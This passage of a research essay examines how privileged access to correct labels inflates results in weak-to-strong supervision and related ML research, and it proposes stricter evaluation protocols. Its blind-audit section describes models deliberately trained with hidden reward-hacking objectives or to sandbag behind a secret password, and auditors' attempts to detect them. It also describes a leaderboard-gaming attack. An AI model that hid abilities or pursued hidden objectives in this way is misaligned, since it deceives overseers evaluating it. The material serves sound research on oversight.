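| Weak-to-strong supervision | Correct labels | Selection, stopping, task construction | No | Stopping: yes. Balanced datasets: **not measured** | Burns and colleagues: 10 points of PGR on language tasks |
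| Automated researchers | Scores against hidden labels | Selection | Weak-to-strong: no. Failures with benchmarks: yes | **Not measured** | **Not measured** |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Labels for tuning, and tidy datasets | Selection, task construction | No | Datasets: yes | Canavan and colleagues: most methods lost over 10 points when the prompt gave a professor's opinion |

### How the route affects the size of the drop

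Self-correction has the sharpest drop in accuracy, and there the experimenters checked every answer against the key. CommonSenseQA has 1,221 questions, so the first check alone produced 1,221 right-or-wrong results. By comparison, a developer who uses the key to pick one of 20 checkpoints learns at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, from the choice.

Access to every answer doesn't always help so much. In self-distillation, the teacher saw a worked solution to every training problem, but the best version added only 1.3 points. The answer key seems to have mattered more in self-correction because it was used to decide whether to keep an answer, which the model couldn't do well on its own. Other models had the same weakness. Without the key, two rounds of review lowered Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.0% to 36.5%.

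Selection usually distorts results less per use. One of the cleanest measurements comes from domain generalization, where an image classifier learns from several kinds of picture, such as photographs and sketches, and is tested on a kind it hasn't seen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared choosing models by their accuracy on the new kind of picture with choosing them by their accuracy on held-out pictures of the familiar kinds. Using the test pictures to choose raised accuracy by between 0.07 and 1.26 percentage points in four comparisons.

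The effect can be much larger when performance changes a lot during training. In the experiments in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the student's accuracy often peaked early and then fell to about the weak supervisor's level or below it. The choice of when to stop training could then account for the whole improvement.

Selection is also harder for a reader to detect, because the method as written uses no labels. Yu and colleagues point out that even when a protocol forbids selection on test data, researchers can use earlier test results to decide which range of settings to search, and then run a search that follows the protocol.

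Task construction is the hardest route to measure because removing it means building a new dataset. Canavan and colleagues built one, but they first filtered mathematics problems so that each had one correct and one incorrect solution, and that filtering itself requires labels. A new dataset also tends to change several things at once. When they mixed mathematics with political claims, some methods just learned to tell the two sources apart.

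Measuring what a model learned in pretraining requires comparing it with a model pretrained differently. Yu and colleagues tried this on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects. A network pretrained on labelled photographs reached 67.9% accuracy when they trained only its last layer and 65.5% when they trained the whole network. A network pretrained without labels reached 43.4% and 57.3%, respectively. They conclude that much of the original performance came from the pretraining labels rather than from generalization between kinds of picture. The same experiment on a large language model would be far more expensive.

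### Why there is no average effect

The differences in the table are in units that can't be converted into one another. How much accuracy ten points of PGR represent depends on the gap between supervisor and ceiling, while a return of 1.10 is relative to one expert.

Even when results share a unit, which effect is larger can depend on whether one counts points gained or the share of errors removed. On GSM8K, the key raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 8.4 points and GPT-4's by only 2.0, but it removed 35% of GPT-3.5's errors and 44% of GPT-4's. However, GPT-4's gain is just four questions out of 200.

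The comparisons also start from different baselines. The humanoid figure compares settings selected by true return with settings taken from another task, while the PGR figure compares stopping on true labels with stopping on weak ones. Researchers presumably run these comparisons more often where they suspect a large effect, so an average of the published figures would probably be too high even if the units matched.

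### Does progress require ground truth?

The most common justification for using ground truth is that researchers can't otherwise tell whether a method has improved. Burns and colleagues say they allow it "for scientific and evaluation purposes". This is a good argument for scoring with correct labels. Researchers found the failures of unsupervised elicitation, for example, only because they could check the answers.

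The argument is weaker for using ground-truth labels to tune a method or decide when to stop training. EleutherAI reproduced the basic weak-to-strong result while using weak labels to decide when to stop. Hussenot and colleagues found that state divergence, which requires no reward function, usually identified good imitators. Both groups still used the ground truth to evaluate the outcome.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) takes a position between the two. It considers an algorithm incomplete without a method for choosing its settings, but accepts that an incomplete algorithm can be a useful step towards a complete one. It therefore allows researchers to choose settings using the test data if they disclose this and limit their access. That seems right for early exploration, where the aim is to learn whether any version of an idea works, but it doesn't show whether a user could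 find that version without the test data.

### Is a privileged result an upper bound?

For selection, enough labels do give an upper bound, because nobody can choose better from a list of variants than someone who knows the true quality of each one. The bound is most useful when it is low. In the results that Kurenkov and Kolesnikov analyzed, the best of 30 policies trained with the model-based algorithm MOPO scored 78 on the hopping robot, while a behavioural cloning policy picked at random scored 1,794 on average. No method of selecting among those 30 policies could have brought MOPO close to behavioural cloning on that task.

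A high bound is much less informative. Huang and colleagues regard results obtained with the answer key as only "indicative of an oracle's performance". Random guessing among the untried options would have come within two points of GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

When the information enters the training signal, the result may not be an upper bound, because an algorithm can use extra information badly. Baisero and Amato showed that a critic given only the hidden state can do worse than one without it. Cai and colleagues confirm that such a critic is also biased in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Copying an all-knowing expert can also be worse than learning without one, as in the game with several doors. Ebi and colleagues found that even with a sound algorithm, the full state isn't reliably better than a well-chosen part of it.

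### Do rankings survive?

Privileged information may raise every method's score by about the same amount. The scores would then be too high, but a reader could still tell which method is best.

Privileged selection favours methods whose quality depends more on their settings. Suppose the variants of method A have true accuracies that average 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point, while those of method B average 68% with a standard deviation of 3. A user who picks a variant at random should choose A. But if both distributions are normal, a developer who knows every variant's true accuracy and picks the best of 20 can expect about 71.9% from A and 73.6% from B, and would choose B.

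Hussenot and colleagues' results on the humanoid show this pattern. With settings chosen by true return on that task, adversarial imitation scored 1.10 and behavioural cloning 0.65. With settings chosen on any of the other eight tasks, behavioural cloning scored higher. In offline learning, CQL beat PLAS on a simulated two-legged walker, but only for users who could try up to nine or ten policies. Self-correction also does better than plain prompting with the answer key and worse without it. On HotpotQA, which has questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59% with the key and fell to 43% after two rounds without it. That test had only 100 questions, but the larger tests show the same reversal.

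Yu and colleagues reran ten domain generalization algorithms under a stricter protocol and also got a different ranking. They changed both the pretraining and how they tested the models, so the new ranking doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

Privileged information can help some methods more than others without changing their ranking, if the methods are far enough apart. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using true labels to decide when to stop training narrowed the confidence loss's lead over plain training by about 10 points of performance gap recovered (PGR). But with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, that lead had been more than 50 points.

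Good proxies can also preserve the ranking of methods, as AlpacaFarm's simulated preferences did, or at least identify a good method, as state divergence did in imitation learning. Both findings depended on checking the proxy against people or the true reward, and a proxy that passes this check on one kind of task may fail it on another.

Simulated judges are a harder case. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from noisy preferences, uses the same kind of "mistake" teacher as B-Pref, a simulated judge that makes random errors. A ranking of methods that holds under random errors might still change if the judges were consistently fooled by the same trick.

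### When experiments understate a method

Experiments can also make a method look worse than it would be in use. In their coding task, Wen and colleagues counted it as cheating when agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. That was reasonable, because the task represented work that nobody can check, but someone overseeing a real programmer, human or AI, would certainly run the code. Wen and colleagues also ruled out taking the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which an overseer could do without labels. The PGR of 0.47 on code may therefore underestimate how well the method would work for overseers who can use these shortcuts.

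The weak supervisor in these experiments is also a poor substitute for a person in some ways. It labels each example once, without tools or time to investigate. Burns and colleagues mention techniques that could help human supervisors, such as asking one model to criticise another's output or splitting a problem into parts that people can judge, but their main experiments don't use them.

Access to the truth is often partial. Hussenot and colleagues acknowledge that a person can sometimes tell whether a robot succeeded even when nobody can write a reward function. They studied tasks where such judgments are unavailable, too expensive or likely to introduce bias. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov similarly note that two people with the same problem may be able to try different numbers of policies because their equipment and time differ. On the hopping robot, a CQL user who could try three policies instead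 of one would expect about 17% more reward. A test that allowed no trials would underestimate the reward that user could get.

Limits on training can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues' agents had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train each model and couldn't use a stronger model to write the training data. The ban on stronger models is appropriate for studying how to align the most capable model, but a company training a small model would have no reason to follow it.

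An experiment can also understate how well a simple baseline performs. Huang and colleagues examined a writing task on which self-correction had appeared to raise scores from 44.0 to 67.0. The request for a revision described the task more fully than the original prompt. When they put the full instructions in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

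The same experiment can include both help and handicaps. In the weak-to-strong work, balanced classes probably make the language tasks easier than real ones, while a supervisor that can't investigate makes them harder. Nobody has measured both effects on the same task, so even the direction of the combined error is unknown.

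## Stricter protocols

Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by changing who may use the correct answers and when. The table lists six remedies from weakest to strongest.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing every use of labels | Nothing directly, but readers can discount the result | Record-keeping |
| Fixing label-free selection rules in advance | Selection and stopping on the ground truth | Lower scores |
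| Limiting what the scorer reveals | Fitting a method to the test labels | Little feedback on small improvements |
| Sealing tasks and models until the end | Adjusting a method after seeing its score | A new labelled task for every attempt |
| Sandwiching | Any use of expert answers while non-experts supervise the model | Many hours of human work |
| Blind audits of models with a planted flaw | Any use of the answer before the auditors commit themselves | Building the models, which each human team can audit only once |

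### Disclosure

The weakest remedy is a record of who saw which labels, when and how often. It should cover decisions people don't usually think of as tuning, such as rewording a prompt or dropping a dataset on which nothing worked.

Without such a record, readers may have to work it out from the code. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, did this for CLIP, a model known for classifying images without labelled examples of the task. They found that its developers had tuned the prompts and class names on 1.28 million labelled images. According to the developers, tuning the prompts alone raised accuracy by 5%.

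Perez and colleagues ask researchers to list every setting and prompt they considered, and to report how many times they ran the final test, which should ideally be once. They also ask researchers to count validation examples among the labels a method uses. By that rule, a method that trains on 32 examples and tunes on 5,000 uses 5,032 labels.

A reader with this record can roughly estimate the selection noise. The selection advantage is harder to estimate, because the record doesn't show which variant the team would have chosen without the labels.

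### Selection rules fixed in advance

A team can also write down, before seeing any results, how it will choose hyperparameters and checkpoints using only information available in the target setting. Work in three areas of machine learning gives an idea of how much published results depend on less strict tuning.

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers usually test it by taking a fully labelled dataset and hiding most of the labels. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) points out that researchers often keep the full labelled validation set for tuning. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, many studies used 1,000 labels for training and about 7,000 for tuning, although anyone who had those 7,000 labels in a real application would train on them.

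Oliver and colleagues gave every method the same 1,000 rounds of tuning, including a baseline that ignored the unlabelled data. In an earlier paper, one method had cut the error rate on a set of small photographs from 34.85% to 12.36%. In their comparison, it cut the error rate from 20.26% to 16.37%, so the gain shrank from 22.5 percentage points to 3.9. The two papers also used different networks, but much of the original gain probably came from a weak baseline.

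They then asked how many validation examples it takes to tell methods apart. If V̄ is the error rate measured on n examples and E[V] is the true rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|V̄ − E[V]| < p) > 1 − 2 exp(−2np²).

Measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence therefore takes nearly 20,000 examples, a bound that covers every possible error rate. For a rate of 6%, close to that of the better methods on SVHN, the usual normal approximation gives about 2,200, still more than twice the number of training labels. With validation sets of 100 examples, a realistic size for this task, Oliver and colleagues could not tell the methods apart, even when comparing them on the same examples. They didn't measure how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing a method with so few labels.

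Hiding labels also makes the unlabelled data unrealistically clean, because every example belongs to one of the classes the model is learning. When Oliver and colleagues used unlabelled images from other classes, the methods could do worse than training on the labelled images alone.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* measures the effect of the selection rule by comparing nine algorithms on seven image datasets under three rules. One rule keeps the model that is most accurate on held-out pictures of the familiar kinds. Another hides each familiar kind in turn and keeps the settings that do best on the hidden kinds. The third, the oracle rule, uses labelled pictures of the new kind, but allows only 20 queries per algorithm and no early stopping.

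These are some of the accuracies, in per cent. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue, and IRM is an algorithm that looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every kind of picture:

| Selection rule | Plain training, all datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures of familiar kinds | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
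| Each familiar kind hidden in turn | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The oracle raised plain training's average score across all datasets by less than two points. On Colored MNIST, however, it raised IRM's score by 18.4 points and put IRM 11.7 points ahead of plain training, a lead that disappeared under the first rule. Whichever rule the researchers used, no algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average.

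Other researchers have taken up this protocol. *PGrad* (2023) follows it and describes validation on familiar kinds of picture as "the popular setup".

Few-shot learning gives a language model a handful of labelled examples, often inside the prompt. Perez and colleagues asked what happens when those examples are the only labels available. They used 41 kinds of factual question, such as where someone was born, with up to 16 prompt wordings for each. With five labelled examples, they chose a wording by cross-validation, which hides each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts its answer from the others.

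Across nine language models, the chosen wordings were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the wordings that did best on held-out data. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. The best wording seems to have been picked and scored on the same test questions, so part of the gap is probably selection noise.

Perez and colleagues also retuned ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, using 32 labelled examples to choose among 16 combinations of settings. Its average score on eight language tasks was 77.2 with the best combination, 73.9 with a random one and 73.0 with the one that cross-validation picked. Cross-validation was no better than choosing at random, and ADAPET scored below two earlier methods that it had appeared to beat. The comparison may still be unfair to ADAPET, since Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone designed the earlier methods without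 validation data.

A rule that uses no forbidden information can still lead to bad choices. A team can look for a better rule on other tasks with known answers. But if the team tries several rules on the target task and keeps the one that works, it is selecting on the ground truth again.

### Limits on what the scorer reveals

Developers who need feedback from a hidden test set can get it in a restricted form. Exact scores are easy to exploit, even by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* using random labels, which no model can predict more than 50% of the time. They had 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features. They built a classifier from the 500 features that correlated best with the training labels, keeping only features whose correlation had the same sign in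 the holdout data. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets.

Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, lets developers reuse a holdout set many times:

1. The developer submits a model, and the scorer computes its accuracy on the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the scorer adds a little random noise, the scorer returns the training score.
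3. If they differ by more, the scorer returns the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the scorer stops answering.

With a threshold of four points, if a model scores 71% in training and 70% on the holdout set, the protocol reports 71%, so the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If the scores are 80% and 70%, it might report 70.6%, which reduces the budget by one. On the random labels, the reported accuracy was wrong by at most about four points instead of 13.

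The algorithm needs a first estimate that is usually close to the true accuracy. Correctly labelled training data provide one, but a weak-to-strong student has only weak labels. Dwork and colleagues' guarantee also holds for other estimates, such as agreement with the weak labels, but these would often differ from the true accuracy by more than the threshold and soon use up the budget.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simpler rule for machine learning competitions, where a public leaderboard shows each entrant's best score:

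1. The scorer stores the entrant's best published score.
2. It computes the score of each new submission on the hidden labels.
3. If this beats the stored score by more than a set margin, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, it shows the old score again.

A second version calculates its own margin as s/√n, where n is the number of test examples and s is the standard deviation of the per-example difference between the two submissions' errors. If two submissions to a 4,000-example test differ in correctness on 10% of the examples, s is about 0.32 and the margin is half a percentage point.

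The margin blocks a simple attack in which an entrant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50% and takes a majority vote among them. On 4,000 yes-or-no labels, the vote from 400 such submissions would score about 57% but do no better than chance on new data. With exact scores, the error from this attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

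Blum and Hardt also reran a real contest of 1,785 submissions with the Ladder, which changed only a few places in the top ten. The contest had little overfitting, so this is mainly evidence that the Ladder does no harm to a ranking that is already accurate. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. A team of AI agents that share their scores is much like an entrant with many accounts, so the scorer should treat the whole team as one entrant.

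Both algorithms limit selection noise, but the selection advantage remains, because developers can still see which variant does best.

### Sealed tasks

To remove that advantage, developers must finish the method before they get any score on the target task. An outside group can hold the labels and score a single final submission. A team can also develop a method on small models and try it only once on a larger one, much as OpenAI held out GPT-4 in its weak-to-strong study. Perez and colleagues suggest that benchmarks publish a few labelled examples and keep a large test set private.

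The sealed tasks should be as messy as real ones. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing unsupervised methods on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in their most important uses, because standard benchmarks probably make the methods look too good. Building such a dataset requires labels, but people other than the method's developers can build it.

A team can use a sealed task only once, because the labels influence any change the team makes after seeing the result. Teams also need several such tasks, because methods do better on some than on others. If a method's PGR varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over four tasks has a standard error of 0.1, no matter how many questions each task contains.

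Some recent work combines several of these measures. For example, Chen and colleagues (2026) used frozen method descriptions, a hidden benchmark and a separate audit.

### Sandwiching

Even with sealed labels, a small language model is not a realistic stand-in for a human supervisor. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment with human supervisors, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the design and a first trial.

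Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do. They may use any method that doesn't rely on experts or on anything experts have already written. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading medical literature. The non-experts stop when they are convinced they have succeeded, and experts judge the result only after that.

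The trial simplified this design. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task had exam questions from many subjects, and the other had questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per story question, which was not enough time to read the story. On 100 questions per task, people with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

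The answer key still affected whose results were included in the final analysis. Bowman and colleagues hired five people per task and excluded one from each task after seeing everyone's scores without the model. The excluded participants had scored 84% and 89%, against 57% and 49% for the others. Excluding people who already know the answers makes sense in a study of non-experts. But if the lower figures are averages, including everyone would have raised the unaided scores to 62% and 57% and probably made the model's benefit look smaller. The researchers could have avoided these later exclusions by screening people beforehand on separate questions.

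Repeating the experiment creates a larger leak. Researchers usually revise the oversight method after seeing the experts' verdict, then try again. Suppose they test ten sets of instructions on the same medical questions and keep the set whose results the experts rate highest. The non-experts have never seen an expert answer, but the experts' ratings have determined their instructions. Bowman and colleagues say the goal is a technique that works "on the first attempt", without this feedback. Researchers should therefore report the result of their first attempt with new participants on a new subject.

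Sandwiching also requires tasks on which experts still know more than the model. The supply of such tasks shrinks as models improve.

### Blind audits

Researchers can do without experts by creating the ground truth themselves. In a blind audit, one team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and another tries to find it without knowing how the first trained the model. Marks and colleagues ran such an audit in 2025 on a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

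Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added harmless models to test for false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained two models that sandbagged and three harmless ones with distracting habits. To prove that a sandbagging model really had the hidden ability, it had to score at least 10 points higher on some test when given a secret password. The auditors, a group of three or four people, worked in two phases:

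| Phase | Time limit | Access | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 person-hours | Transcripts, prompting and internal activations | 1 of 5 |
| Second | 80 person-hours | Training on up to 16 correct demonstrations | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The auditors had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagging model and no more than 50% to any harmless one, and present evidence that a referee found clear. They didn't learn the results of the first phase before starting the second. After the game, both teams tried further techniques, some of which looked promising. Taylor and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that the auditors could have won, because by then everyone knew the answers.

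A human team can't repeat an auditing game once it knows the answer, but an AI agent can start each run with no memory of the last. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 flaws, and had an agent audit each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent found the flaw in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool.

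Repeatable games let researchers tune their tools on the same models they later use to report results. Sheshadri and colleagues developed tools on 12 of their 56 models and included those 12 in their overall results. In one of their two case studies, a tool that reads the model's activations raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but that model was one of the 12. Results on the other 44 alone would be a cleaner test.

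A planted flaw also gives the auditors information they wouldn't have about an ordinary model. Taylor and colleagues' auditors knew they were looking for sandbagging. Every model in *AuditBench* has a flaw, and the agent gets ten guesses at what it is. Someone auditing a new model doesn't know whether it has a flaw, and any flaw may be of a kind nobody has thought of.

Planting a flaw may also make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a single narrow behaviour into a model changes a small, readable part of it, whereas a flaw that develops by itself may be more diffuse. The agent's success also depended heavily on how they planted the flaw. Across groups of models that differed only in training method, its success rate, averaged over tools, ranged from 51.3% of runs on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest.

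### A redesigned study

Suppose a team wants to test a new loss function for weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to decide whether a summary of a technical report contains a false statement. The team will train 20 variants, with different settings and seeds. Its original plan uses the correct labels throughout, so the team rewrites it:

| Decision | Original plan | Redesigned plan |
|---|---|---|
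| Choosing the dataset | The one that worked best in a pilot | An outside group draws one by lot |
| Class balance | Half true, half false | Whatever balance the dataset has |
| Training the supervisor | Correct labels for the same kind of report | Correct labels for shorter reports, which people can check |
| Stopping | Highest true accuracy | Best agreement with held-out weak labels |
| Choosing a variant | Highest true accuracy | Best agreement with held-out weak labels |
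| Final test | The 1,000 questions used for the choices above | 1,000 sealed questions, opened once |

The supervisor still learns from correct labels, because they represent what human overseers already know. If the loss function needs the share of true statements, the team estimates it from the weak labels. The team hands over its code and the name of the chosen variant before the outside group opens the sealed questions. It trains the ceiling model only after this handover, and tunes it thoroughly on other correctly labelled questions, because a poor ceiling would raise the PGR.

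The outside group then scores every variant. It also uses a separate set of 1,000 labelled questions to find out which variant and checkpoint the original plan would have picked. Suppose the results on the sealed questions are:

| Model | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60% | 0 |
| Average of the 20 variants | 65% | 0.25 |
| Variant chosen with weak labels | 67% | 0.35 |
| Variant chosen with correct labels | 72% | 0.60 |
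| Ceiling | 80% | 1 |

The study reports a PGR of 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.09 if the errors in the three scores are independent. If the variant chosen with correct labels had scored 73% on the questions used to choose it, selecting and scoring on the same questions would have given a PGR of 0.65. Of the 0.30 difference, 0.05 is selection noise and 0.25 is selection advantage. Removing only the noise gives 0.60, which the team can also publish if it states what the figure depends on.

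Comparing the selected variant with the average of all the variants shows whether the label-free rule helped. Here the rule gained two points over the average. If it had picked a variant worse than average, as cross-validation did with ADAPET, the team would still have had to report that variant.

The outside group can draw only from datasets with correct answers, so the protocol still depends on ground truth in one way, and no redesign can include questions that nobody can answer.

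### Objections

Hidden labels make debugging slower. A programmer who accidentally swaps "true" and "false" will probably notice within minutes by checking the accuracy, but a team without labels might train on the mistake for weeks. Teams can do most of their debugging on separate tasks with open labels. Sheshadri and colleagues took a similar approach, using quick checks on their 12 development models because a full audit for every design decision would have been impractical. A bug that appears only on the sealed task will still go unnoticed until the end.

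A team that gets a PGR of 0.05 also can't tell from that single score whether the idea was bad, the weak labels were too poor or the selection rule picked the wrong variant. It can open the labels afterwards and investigate, as Taylor and colleagues did with their models, but it then needs a fresh task to test any fix. This is a serious drawback where labelled tasks are scarce, and a good reason to save sealed tests for methods that already work on open ones.

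The strongest objection is that real settings often offer some trusted answers. A company might pay experts to spend a week checking 100 outputs, and for tasks like those in BASALT, people can watch the result. A test that allows no labels would then underestimate what the company could achieve.

Even a small set of labels can be valuable when the variants differ a lot. In the earlier example of 20 unequal variants, choosing with 500 labels raised the expected accuracy from 70% to about 77%, and choosing with 100 would still raise it to about 76%. Perez and colleagues, however, found that 32 labels did not help them choose settings for ADAPET, where the variants were closer together and the same labels also had to be used for training. Their preliminary analysis suggested that doing better than a random choice would take several thousand labels.

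A study can handle this by giving its developers a trusted set no larger than real overseers could obtain, and counting every label in it. Better still, it can report results for several sizes, such as 0, 30, 100 and 500 labels, much as budget curves do for offline learning. The labels should also have the limitations of real ones. If experts could reliably check only the shorter reports, the trusted set should contain only shorter reports, and its labels should include any mistakes the experts make on them.
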